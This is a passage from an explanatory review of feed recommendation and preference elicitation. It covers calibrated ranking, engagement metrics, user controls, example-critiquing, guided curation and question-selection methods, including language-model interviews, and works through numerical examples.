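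*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) traces the problem to how the scores are added up. Suppose our reader is in the mood for news on 60% of visits, science on 30% and humour on 10%, and reads only the best post of the right kind. A second news post is then useful only if it turns out better than the first. Under the paper's simplest assumption about how quality varies, the expected gain from adding the *k*th post of a category is

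gain = probability of wanting the category / k

The first news post adds 0.60, the second 0.30 and the sixth 0.10, the same as the first humour post. The ten posts that add the most are six news posts, three science posts and one humour post, exactly in proportion to the reader's moods. If the reader read all ten posts and enjoyed each one independently, every news post would add 0.60 and the best list would be all news. Real feed readers fall between these two cases, so the right mix depends partly on how much they read and how quickly similar posts lose their value.

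### Ranking towards a target

Steck's remedy is calibrated ranking, which chooses a list by its total score and by how closely it matches a target mix:

value of list = (1 − λ) × total score − λ × distance from target

The setting λ runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which ignores the scores. Steck measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of proportions:

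distance = Σ target share × ln(target share / actual share)

The distance between the target and actual shares is zero when they match and grows quickly when a small category disappears. Steck blends 1% of the target into the actual shares to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose our reader wants 60% news, 30% science and 10% humour in ten slots. The best news post scores 0.90, and each one after it scores 0.01 less. Science posts start at 0.80 and drop by 0.02 each, and the best joke scores 0.70. The tenth news post still scores 0.81, more than the best science post, so sorting by score fills all ten slots with news.

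| News / science / humour | Total score | Distance | Value at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 / 0 | 8.55 | 1.54 | 3.51 |
| 7 / 3 / 0 | 8.43 | 0.37 | 4.03 |
| 8 / 1 / 1 | 8.42 | 0.15 | 4.13 |
| 7 / 2 / 1 | 8.37 | 0.03 | 4.17 |
| 6 / 3 / 1 | 8.29 | 0 | 4.15 |

Matching the target exactly lowers the total score by only 3%. But at λ = 0.5 the formula selects seven news posts and two science posts, and it selects the exact mix only when λ is above about 0.74. That threshold would change if the scores were on a different scale, so a reader couldn't be expected to choose λ sensibly.

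Checking every possible list would take too long, so Steck's program builds one item by item, always adding the item that most improves the list's value. Most later studies follow the same general procedure, according to a survey also called *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025). Short lists limit what any procedure can do. *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations* (Kaya and Bridge, 2019) gives the example of a 60/30/10 profile and five slots, where humour's 10% share comes to half an item.

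Steck tested the method on about 10 million viewings derived from film ratings, hiding some viewings and counting how many of them the recommendations recovered. With ten recommendations, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut the average distance from 0.677 to 0.274, while the share recovered fell only from 20.9% to 19.9%. At λ = 0.99, the share fell to 9.0%. Longer lists could be balanced with less loss of accuracy. With fifty recommendations, λ = 0.95 cut the distance from 0.185 to 0.037, while the share recovered fell from 46.4% to 45.3%. Steck measured how well the lists predicted viewers' behaviour but didn't ask viewers whether they preferred the balanced ones.

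The target in these tests came from each viewer's history, so it was a revealed preference. A person who watched too many game clips last year would get the same proportion again. Lin and colleagues (2024) add that a long history may reflect interests the person has since dropped. The formula doesn't require a historical target, though, so a platform could use a stated one. Steck also suggests giving some weight to categories outside the person's history. This is close to what the PILOT participant wanted from the 10% of the algorithm that didn't listen. If a tenth of our reader's feed went to new topics, the target would become 54% news, 27% science, 9% humour and 10% something else.

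### A share of posts is not a share of attention

People pay more attention to the top of a list than to the bottom. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos, 2023) therefore weights each item by the attention its position receives. One common set of weights gives the first slot 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the tenth 0.29.

With these weights, showing our reader's six news posts first, then the three science posts, then the joke gives the right number of each but divides attention roughly 73/21/6. Putting news in slots 1, 3 and 7 to 10, science in 2, 5 and 6, and the joke in 4 brings the split to about 60/30/10. Finding the best order is hard in general. But Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos prove that, for one measure of closeness and when each item belongs to a single category, a simple step-by-step method always achieves at least two-thirds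 of the best possible match.

Items also vary in length. A ten-minute video and a one-line joke each fill one slot, so a reader who asks for "30% science" may mean a share of posts, a share of minutes or something vaguer, such as how much of the feed feels like science. Three science posts in every ten and an all-science feed two days a week both come to about 30%, but they are different feeds. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos argue for getting the mix right within each session, since people may give up on a system after one bad session.

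There may also be too few good posts to fill a target mix. Suppose there is only one good science post today, and the next two score 0.30 and 0.20. In the example above, λ = 0.5 now gives eight news posts, one science post and one joke. At λ = 0.99, the setting Steck used by default, the feed includes both weak science posts to keep the proportions exact. The system can't infer which feed the reader would prefer from the 60/30/10 target, because an ideal mix doesn't specify how to rank the alternatives. The reader might prefer extra news, older science posts they missed, or a shorter feed. A mix control should probably prompt readers for this preference, or at least indicate when it can't meet the target.

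### Why time spent doesn't reveal the right mix

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how a platform can go wrong if it tries to avoid these questions by testing different mixes and keeping the one that holds people longest. This can happen even if the platform cares only about its users. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

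Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and treats the second one's preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of a post while the person still wants to read.
- *W* is the value of what the person could be doing instead.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the person still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post pulls the person on to the next one without any decision. The researchers call this moreishness.

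The expected length of a session, in posts, and its expected benefit are

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts the person wanted. The second covers the posts they went on to view only because they couldn't stop, which add to the length and subtract from the benefit. If the expected benefit is negative, the person stays away.

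When a platform mixes several sources at random, the mix's *p*, *q* and *v* are the averages of the sources' *p*, *q* and *v*, weighted by each source's share. Suppose someone likes both science videos and game clips, and *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8 for both. Science videos have a value of 2 and a moreishness of 0, while game clips have a value of 2.5 and a moreishness of 0.9.

| Share of clips | Expected posts viewed | Expected benefit |
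|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The best mix for this person has about 44% clips. A platform that measured only session length would keep adding clips until they made up about 98% of the feed. At that point, the person would get almost nothing from visiting, and slightly more clips would make them quit. This would look sudden to the platform because every earlier increase in clips had lengthened the person's sessions.

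Session length can mislead even when moreishness isn't the cause. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that whenever the longest sessions and the most beneficial ones come from different content, the content with longer sessions is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per post. An example of the second kind is a series of instructional videos that could have been one short video.

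They suggest surveying users to find out which situation a platform is in. If people's satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed.

The model can explain why time spent is a poor guide to the right mix, but it has two limits. It assumes that the planner is right, which the snack and audio experiments give reason to doubt. It also can't explain why people want variety, because it averages the sources, so a clip is worth the same after nine other clips as after nine science videos.

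### Sliders for topics and values

If neither post ratings nor time spent can supply the mix, people could set it themselves. Gobo, which researchers at the MIT Media Lab launched in 2017, let people adjust a combined feed of their social media posts with controls for qualities such as seriousness, rudeness and political perspective. The political control came closest to setting the mix, since people could ask for a wider range of views. But Gobo's designers chose the qualities and how to detect them, so people who wanted more local news or fewer repeated stories had no control for that.

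Jaron Harambam and colleagues studied controls for news recommendations in 2019, using a prototype and four focus groups with 21 Dutch news readers. Participants valued a profile they could understand and adjust, and liked being able to influence the algorithm, especially when they could connect a control to a personal goal. Some doubted that the controls did anything. The controls people liked in these discussions may differ from the ones they would use at home.

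Some evidence suggests that people use such controls differently. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Max Harper and colleagues let people adjust the same film recommender. The participants' settings varied substantially, so a single default would have suited many of them badly.

Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) let people rank their feeds by values. A language model labeled each post with the values it expressed, drawn from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and people used sliders to set how much each value should count. In two experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people could produce feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these feeds differed considerably from the engagement ranking. This is the best evidence here that sliders can change a feed in the intended direction, and it fits the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found between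 people's values and what X amplifies.

Taking the list of values from an established theory is easier to defend than inventing one, but it doesn't avoid partition dependence. The refined version of Schwartz's theory splits universalism into three entries (concern for others, concern for nature, and tolerance) but gives pleasure only one. Someone who set every slider to the same level would give universalism three times the weight of pleasure without meaning to.

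Value sliders also don't set the proportions of a feed. If our reader gives caring a weight of 3 and achievement a weight of 1, posts about caring will tend to score higher, and sorting by score could fill the feed with them. The reader may have expected roughly three posts about caring for every one about achievement. To produce that mix, the system would have to treat the numbers as target shares and rank posts to match them, as Steck does with genres. A slider's label should make clear whether it sets a weight or a share, and a running count of the posts in each category would let people check the mix.

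Researchers could test whether people can set a good mix by having them choose target shares with sliders. For several weeks, each person's feed would alternate between the mix they chose and a somewhat less varied one, without them knowing which they were seeing. If people preferred the less varied feed both at the end of each session and a week later, their slider settings would show the same bias toward too much variety as the students' snack plans.

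## Choosing among real examples and guided curation

The drawback of both sliders and written descriptions is that people have to say what they want before they see any of it. A feed builder could start with real posts instead. Our news reader may never think to mention headlines that predict disaster, but will object to the first one that appears. As Pu and Chen (2008) point out in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, people notice some of their preferences only when something violates them. A traveller doesn't think to name an airport to avoid until the system proposes a flight that connects there.

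Judging a real post takes less remembering than describing a feed, because people only have to notice what pleases or bothers them about the post. To describe a feed, they have to search their memory for criteria, and the MBA students who did this for their own decisions missed about half. But people may not think about a feature that barely varies among the examples. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a shopper who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The best matches all have 14-inch screens and weigh about three kilograms, so the shopper may never consider asking for a lighter laptop.

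### How example-critiquing works

In *example-critiquing*, the system shows candidate items and the user says what is wrong with them. Viappiani and colleagues illustrate this with a student who is looking for housing and has asked for the lowest rent. She would also like an unfurnished place less than ten minutes from the university, but hasn't said so.

| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
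|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | room | 17 | yes |
| B | 500 | room | 32 | yes |
| C | 600 | apartment | 14 | no |
| D | 600 | studio | 5 | no |
| E | 650 | apartment | 32 | no |
| F | 700 | studio | 2 | yes |
| G | 800 | apartment | 7 | no |

The system first shows A, the cheapest, and she objects that it is furnished. The system adds "unfurnished" to its list of her preferences, keeps the wish for low rent, and shows C. She objects to the 14-minute journey and asks for less than ten minutes. The system adds that too and shows D, which she would have chosen if she had studied the whole table.

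Some systems keep no such list and look for something similar to the last item but without the fault the user just pointed out. With such a system, the student goes from A to C and, after asking for a shorter journey, to G. When she complains about the price of G, the system shows her C again, and she can go back and forth between the two without ever seeing D.

Direct questions could also steer her towards the wrong choice. If the system asked whether she wanted a room, a studio or an apartment, she might answer "apartment" only because apartments are usually unfurnished, and the system would then favour C or G over D. Decision analysts would call the apartment a means objective, something a person asks for because they expect it to bring what they really want. A reader does the same when they ask for a particular newspaper because they trust its fact-checking.

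The system's record of the student's preferences will be rough. It may, for instance, treat a twelve-minute journey as worse than she does. It can make up for this by showing several options at once and letting her pick. Pu and Chen give the number that guarantees the best option is among them:

number of options = ((1 + ε) / (1 − ε))^d

Here *d* is the number of preferences and ε is the largest proportional error in how the system measures each one. With errors of up to 25%, three preferences require about 5 options, five require 13, and ten require 165. These numbers don't depend on the size of the catalogue, which helps when a feed has thousands of candidate posts. But a page-long description can easily contain more than ten preferences, and few readers would look through hundreds of posts to correct for the errors.

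### Examples that bring out unstated wishes

If the system shows only the best matches, the student may stop too early. The two cheapest options are both furnished rooms, so she may conclude that students can't get anything else and settle for A. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add other examples, which they call suggestions.

One earlier method suggests extremes, such as F, which is two minutes from the university. But F is furnished and costs 700 francs, so it gives the false impression that living nearby is expensive. Another method, based on variety, might suggest E, which differs from A in every respect, but the student could get each of E's features for less elsewhere.

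Viappiani and colleagues prefer to suggest an option that isn't the best match now but probably would be if the person stated one more preference. Only A and B are cheaper than D, so D becomes a serious contender if the student cares about something on which it beats both. The method estimates the chance of this for each feature she hasn't mentioned. D is 12 minutes closer than A, the nearer of the two, and journeys in the table span 30 minutes, which gives 0.40. The method halves this to 0.20 because she might prefer to live further away. The figures for type and furniture are 0.50 each. If there is a 50% chance that she has a preference about any given feature, then

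chance that D becomes a contender = 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.50)(1 − 0.5 × 0.20)(1 − 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.49

C scores 0.45, B 0.125 and F 0.025, so the system would suggest D and C. Once the student sees them next to A, she can tell that there are unfurnished places for 200 francs more and that it's worth saying she wants one.

In simulations with catalogues of various sizes, this method uncovered more than 90% of the users' hidden preferences, while random suggestions uncovered at most 25%. Because the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, the researchers also tested it on people using FlatFinder, a website that listed real student housing. During the winter of 2004–05, some visitors saw the six best matches, while others saw the three best matches and three suggestions. Among 63 active users, those who got suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, compared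 with 0.64 for the others, although both groups went through about three rounds of critiques.

In a second study, 40 students used both versions under supervision, in one order or the other. They then went through all 100 listings and picked the one that seemed best. The researchers counted a choice made with either version as accurate if it matched this pick.

| Search | Accurate choices | Preferences stated | Rounds of critiques |
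|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first search: no suggestions | 45% | 5.30 | 5.60 |
| Group 1, second search: suggestions | 80% | 6.15 | 4.55 |
| Group 2, first search: suggestions | 72% | 5.44 | 4.05 |
| Group 2, second search: no suggestions | 67% | 4.50 | 6.25 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 78% compares the 45% with the 80%, but the students who reached 80% were on their second search. For first searches alone, accuracy was 45% without suggestions and 72% with them. That difference is large, but with about twenty people in each group, some of it could be luck. Practice alone doesn't seem to explain the first group's improvement, since the second group did no better on its second search.

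It's less clear why suggestions helped. Among students who missed their favourite on the first search, 83% of those who then stated more preferences found it on the second, compared with 45% of the rest. This fits the idea that suggestions work by bringing out hidden criteria. But a test of whether the extra preferences accounted for the gain in accuracy was inconclusive (p = 0.14). The suggestions may also have helped simply by showing students good apartments.

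Students also chose more expensive housing when they saw suggestions, with an average rent of 570 francs compared with 532 without them. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign of greater satisfaction, and the accuracy figures partly support this. But a shop could get the same increase by choosing suggestions that sell more expensive products, so higher spending is poor evidence that suggestions serve the user.

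When no option has everything, people have to decide what to give up. *Evaluating product search and recommender systems for E-commerce environments* (Pu, Chen and Kumar, 2008) describes an interface that helps them do this. Someone who likes an apartment can ask for a bigger one and mark the distance and the kitchen as things they would compromise on, and the system then searches for apartments that fit. People who used it finished faster, made fewer errors and chose more accurately than people who used an ordinary sortable list. Pu and Chen report another experiment in which 36 people tried both composing such trade-offs themselves and picking from ones the system proposed, such as a camera that is lighter and thinner but has less zoom. They chose more accurately, with less mental effort and more confidence, when they composed their own.

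A feed is a harder case than housing. Apartments are listed with their rent and distance, but a language model would have to rate posts for alarmism. The student also needed only one apartment, whereas our reader needs a steady supply of posts. Contrasting examples should still help. If the reader has asked for calm news about the United States, the system could include a calm opinion piece and a calm report from Kenya, then use the reader's reactions to learn whether either belongs in the feed.

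### What people point to in a post

In *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*, Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024) first studied what people notice in their own feeds, then designed a way to teach a feed by example. The study's 24 participants, six each from Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok and Twitter, sent in the first ten posts they saw and were comfortable sharing. On a video call, they sorted these posts into the upper, middle and lower parts of an ideal feed, or into a pile to remove. For each post, they and a researcher wrote at least one "signal", a short statement that names part of the post and explains why it matters, for example that the author is someone the participant knows in person.

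The participants produced 411 signals and relied heavily on who had written each post, moving posts up because they knew or admired the author or had enjoyed their earlier posts. When the researchers asked which features they prioritised, 17 of the 24 explicitly put the account ahead of the content. Five of the other seven used TikTok, where people mostly watch strangers' videos for entertainment. Popowski and colleagues' ranker doesn't use authorship, so it couldn't have acted on many of these preferences.

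People also had mixed feelings about individual posts, which a like or dislike can't express. One participant had no interest in the Grammy Awards but kept a post about them to stay up to date. Another disliked an offensive picture but still wanted to see posts from the person who had shared it. Some preferences depended on mood, such as wanting short posts when stressed, and one participant wished they could mute a category for a day. Many participants also had trouble stating general preferences while seeing so little of their feed, because what they wanted changed with what they saw.

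Feng and colleagues propose an approach called interactive machine teaching, in which people who know a subject but not machine learning train a system. The teacher repeats three steps:

- *Planning.* Decide what the system should learn and collect examples.
- *Explaining.* Show the system the examples and point out what matters in them.
- *Reviewing.* Let the system judge new items, correct its mistakes, and change the examples if necessary.

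In one proposed design, a reader can open up a post they like to see its author, text, images, hashtags and topics, each with a plus and a minus button. Our reader could press plus on the reporter and minus on a hashtag. The system would save these choices in folders, and each folder could become a separate feed. The reader could see from that feed what the system had learned, and correct it with the same buttons. In another design, the reader chooses how many posts to see before the feed stops and prompts them for comments in plain language, while they still remember the posts.

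Feng and colleagues did not test these designs with users. PILOT's clickable labels are the most similar to them, and its users found it helpful to point at part of a post. But a researcher helped write the signals in the study, so they may be clearer than what people would produce on their own.

### Ten coins for eight posts

Critiques and taught examples build up a person's preferences one post at a time. In *guided curation*, a more structured task, people first state their values and then use them to select, reject and order real items. The main study of it is *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), whose participants were Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news.

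The study began with a survey that compared what people did with what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute, with a timer on the screen, to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. In each set, four posts came from sources the researchers classed as low-quality: an untrustworthy news outlet, a conspiracy page and two highly partisan pages. The other four came from a trustworthy news outlet, a fact-checker and two science publications.

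People can use coins to show what mix of posts they want, which they can't do by rating single posts. Each coin they give to one kind of post leaves one fewer for the others. Our reader could give six coins to news, three to science and one to humour.

Kim and colleagues looked for people with a gap between their revealed and stated preferences, meaning that they reacted to a low-quality post after one minute of scrolling but gave that kind of content no more than one coin. This test is easy to meet. Someone who spread their ten coins almost evenly across eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, and liked a single partisan post would qualify. Of the 38 people who met the other requirements, 34 had a gap by this definition.

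The researchers invited only these people to an interview and analysed the 20 usable interviews. In the survey, these 20 participants had reacted about as often to low-quality sources as to high-quality ones, but had given significantly more coins to the high-quality sources. Because the researchers selected them for this kind of difference, the result can't show how common or how large the gap is among young adults. Participants also had to react instinctively under time pressure in the first task, but could take their time allocating the coins.

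### Curating for an invented person

In interviews lasting about an hour, each participant chose one of three invented people, who was either a liberal activist aged 24, a politically curious but undecided 18-year-old, or a conservative aged 21. They described the values that should guide this person's feed. Then, acting as its designer, they built the feed from 15 posts, ordering some and discarding others while explaining their decisions aloud. Finally, they compared their feed with one that ranked the posts by their Facebook engagement.

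The researchers compared the two rankings using rank-biased overlap, which measures how much two lists agree on the first item, the first two, the first three and so on, with more weight on the top places. The curated feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random selections of the same posts did, by about 0.67 standard deviations. Participants therefore tended to put popular posts lower or leave them out, rather than just ignoring popularity. They also put more trustworthy sources near the top, and their mix of left and right was about as even as the engagement feed's. The researchers had deliberately supplied posts from both sides, so this balance took less effort than it would on a real platform.

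Six values guided these decisions: balance, accuracy, sensitivity (avoiding inflammatory or very negative posts), informativeness, relevance and entertainment. Balance and accuracy dominated the discussions. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy, nine informativeness, seven relevance and only five entertainment.

With real posts, people had to decide what to do when these values conflicted. One participant was happy to include some entertainment as long as "the facts come first". Another welcomed it until people started trading insults. A third hesitated over whether to keep a post for its accuracy or remove it for sensitivity, since it was likely to turn the two parties against each other. Someone who simply asked for "accurate and civil" posts might never have noticed that the two can conflict.

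Participants could also express wishes about the feed as a whole. One placed Fox News and CNN next to each other so the reader wouldn't see a long run of one kind of content. Some participants also considered the context around a post, moving posts up because of labels such as "Your friend liked", which the researchers had added to four posts at random.

Four participants built feeds much like the engagement feed, two of them on purpose. One of these two reasoned that a company wants to keep people on its site for as long as possible, and the other that something unusual would draw the user in. The researchers had asked everyone to act as the designer of a recommendation system, so this was a reasonable way to understand the task, and their feeds reveal little about what these two would like to read.

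The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up favouring controversial posts. A system that learned from their selections could learn the opposite of their stated values, which is a serious problem for guided curation. A reliability rating next to each source might help, but only if people accept the rating. Three of the four exceptions were Republicans, and the sample included only four Republicans. Kim and colleagues attribute the two failed attempts to unfamiliarity with American politics and news outlets, but disagreement about which outlets deserve trust could also have contributed.

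Participants were generally more satisfied with their own feeds than with the engagement feed, which some found stressful. The comparison is weak because nobody had personalised the engagement feed and people may favour a feed they have just made.

A larger limitation is that participants were curating for someone else. Kim and colleagues used invented people so that participants could speak freely without defending their own habits. But people may have higher-minded ideas about what a stranger should read than about what they want to read themselves. One participant included a post because it would be "good for" the invented person to consider what most people thought. The curated feeds resembled participants' coin allocations more closely than the engagement feed did, which is some evidence that participants drew on their own values. But both tasks invited people to choose what they approved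 of, so the results could agree and still poorly predict what someone would be glad, a week later, to have read.

To test this directly, researchers could have people with and without a gap curate posts from their own feeds, then build each person a ranker from those choices. Each person would use it for several weeks and compare it with one built from their written description. Building the ranker would be difficult because 15 posts can fit many different rules. If our reader discards three angry opinion pieces that have no links, the system can't determine whether the reason was the anger, the opinion or the missing link. It could prompt the reader to explain, though the jam experiment suggests that explaining a preference can distort it. It could also show a calm opinion piece with a link and record what the reader does, using statistical methods to choose such comparisons.

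### When judging posts changes the standard

People may also change their standards as they sort. Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*. In their study, nine practitioners graded language model outputs as good or bad to help a tool build automatic checks that matched their judgment. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, while others reinterpreted an existing one after seeing what the model tended to produce.

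When people add a criterion, they have usually learned something about what they want. Our reader might accept nine accurate reports, reject the tenth because its headline is frightening, and realise that tone matters. The reader would then probably remove some of the first nine on a second look. The housing study gives this view some support, since students who stated more preferences on their second search were more likely to find the apartment they still liked best after seeing every listing.

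A change in how strictly someone applies a criterion is harder to interpret. After five furious posts, an irritable one may seem calm, and the reader might keep it even though they would have rejected it at the start. This is instability, because the reader's answer depends on the order of the posts. But a reader might also sensibly relax a standard after learning what is available, for example by settling for a named source after discovering that hardly any posts link to an original document.

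A feed builder can test for the difference by showing some of the early posts again at the end, reordered and mixed with new ones. If the reader now rejects the frightening headlines wherever they appear, the new standard is probably real. If the answers depend on the neighbouring posts, the system should record a general dislike of frightening headlines rather than a precise cut-off.

Either way, the reader should settle the inconsistency, as when slider settings conflict with a chosen sample feed. The system could put two posts that got conflicting answers side by side and ask which answer to keep.

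## How a system can choose what to ask

To find out why our news reader discarded three opinion pieces, a feed builder could show another post or ask about length, region or humour. Every question takes the reader's time, so the system needs a way to estimate which answer would help most and decide when to stop.

### Features, weights and probabilities

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) sets out a few assumptions that statistical methods for choosing questions usually share. Each item is a list of features, such as whether a post is calm or has a link. The user has a weight for each feature, and the value of an item is the sum of the weights of the features it has. A user with weights of 2 for calm, 1 for a link and −1 for opinion values a calm report with a link at 3 and a calm opinion piece without one at 1.

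People don't always choose the post they value more, especially when the two are close. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference in value into a probability:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

If the values are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 raises it to 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88%.

The system doesn't know the weights, so it keeps a list of possible ones and gives each a probability. After every answer, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

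new probability of the weights ∝ old probability × chance of this answer given those weights

Suppose our reader's weight for calm is either 2 or 0, and the system at first treats both as equally likely. It shows two posts that differ only in tone, and the reader picks the calm one. A reader with a weight of 2 would pick the calm one 88% of the time, and a reader with a weight of 0 would pick it half the time. The probability that the weight is 2 therefore rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 64%. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 76%.

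### Information gain and the value of information

One way to choose a question is to pick the one that should reduce uncertainty the most. Statisticians measure uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the probability of one possible user. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The system can't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers:

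expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

The other way is to ask how much the answer would improve what the system does next. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question like this:

value of information = average value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now

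By this measure, a question has no value if no answer to it would change the system's choice, even if the system would learn a lot about the person.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose a feed builder can offer three feeds to a new user, who is one of three kinds of reader. The table shows how likely each kind is and how much that kind of reader would enjoy each feed, from 0 to 10.

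| Kind of reader | Probability | Short reports | Long reports | Reports and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmer | 50% | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Studier | 30% | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Debater | 20% | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The system can ask "Do you prefer short or long posts?" or "Do you want opinion pieces?" Skimmers would answer "short" and the others "long". Only debaters want opinion pieces. For simplicity, we assume everyone answers accurately.

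The initial uncertainty is 1.49 bits. The question about length splits the readers evenly and leaves an average of 0.49 bits, a gain of 1 bit. The question about opinion leaves 0.76 bits, a gain of 0.72 bits. A system that maximises information gain would ask about length.

If the system asks nothing, its best choice is short reports, with an average value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.5. If it asks about length and the reader answers "short", the reader is a skimmer and the system can provide a feed worth 8. If the answer is "long", the reader could be a studier or a debater, so the best choice is long reports, worth 5.6 on average. Asking the question therefore raises the overall average to 6.8, a gain of 0.3 points.

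If the system asks about opinion and the answer is "yes", it can give a debater a feed worth 9. If the answer is "no", short reports are worth 7.625 on average. The overall average is 7.9, so this question is worth 1.4 points. The system learns less about the reader from this question, but the question is worth far more because it prevents the one serious mistake, giving a debater a feed without opinion. Skimmers and studiers barely mind getting each other's feeds.

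A system can also use the value of information to decide when to stop. It should ask only while the best remaining question is worth more than the effort of answering it. Suppose the reader's effort in answering a question is equivalent to losing 1 point. The question about opinion is worth asking. If the answer is "yes", there is nothing left to learn. If it is "no", asking about length would raise the average value from 7.625 to 8, a gain of only 0.375, so the system should stop, whereas a system that stopped only when it was certain would ask again.

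This rule evaluates only the next question, so it can miss a better plan. If each answer took away half a point, the best plan would be to ask about length first and about opinion only if the reader said "long". After these deductions, that plan is worth 7.45, compared with 7.40 for asking about opinion and stopping. The rule would miss it because the question about length is worth only 0.3 by itself. Planning whole sequences avoids this problem, but the number of possible sequences grows very quickly.

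Information gain remains popular partly because it is easier to calculate than the value of information. Calculating the value of information requires knowing how much each kind of reader would enjoy each feed, which is close to what the questions are meant to find out.

### Letting a language model ask

The statistical approach needs a list of features before it can ask anything. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tried doing without one. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model reads the conversation so far and writes the next question, with no explicit calculation of what it would learn. They tested three types of question:

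- *Generated examples.* The model invents a case and asks for a verdict, such as whether the person would read an article about fusion cooking.
- *Yes-or-no questions.* An example is whether the person enjoys reading about health and wellness.
- *Open-ended questions.* The model might ask which hobbies the person has and what draws them to these.

Each of the 388 participants spent five minutes specifying either which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept as valid. GPT-4 asked questions and then predicted each person's answers to new cases. For comparison, some participants instead wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled real news stories, which the researchers chose either at random or to cover a wide range of subjects.

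Li and colleagues measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answers, and how quickly this rose during the five minutes. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs in all three tasks, though the bread result could have been chance. The other two types did better than written paragraphs in some tasks but not others. For articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than labelling real stories. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

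In the email task, predictions based on written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A feed that followed a rule like this literally would remove posts that the person who wrote it wanted.

The researchers also checked whether talking to the model had changed people's preferences. They compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after an interview with the share after writing a paragraph, and saw no difference. This suggests that the interviews didn't shift the group's preferences overall, but individual shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, and writing a paragraph could itself have changed people's views.

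### Combining the two approaches

OPEN, the system that Handa and colleagues built a year later, gives the calculation back to a statistical model and leaves the language to GPT-4. For news articles, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. The system draws a large number of imaginary users with different weights. The weights vary more for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
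3. It considers comparisons between two options with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain. Ten features allow 990 such comparisons.
4. GPT-4 turns the comparison into an ordinary question and writes a sample article for each option.
5. After the answer, the system gives more weight to the imaginary users who would probably have answered the same way, and draws a new set that resembles them.

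Handa and colleagues had about 40 people use each version of the system for five minutes, then choose between two real *New York Times* articles 15 times. They scored each version by how much its predictions improved and how soon.

The system performed worse when the researchers replaced any part of it. Given the same questions and answers, GPT-4 predicted people's choices less well than the statistical model did. When GPT-4 chose the comparisons, the statistical model got less information from people's answers. Performance also dropped when participants saw bare lists of features instead of sentences, and one of them wrote, "I was thoroughly confused".

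When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of comparison. Free-form answers therefore seem to carry a lot of information, but OPEN's statistical model couldn't process them. A system that could use both free-form answers and comparisons might do better than one limited to either.

Participants also ranked the ten features. Predictions based on these rankings were less accurate than those based on the weights OPEN had learned. The researchers take this to mean that people's own rankings are a poor guide to their preferences. But a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than the next. The researchers filled in these differences with a fixed formula, which may have caused some of the error.

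### How much the questions add

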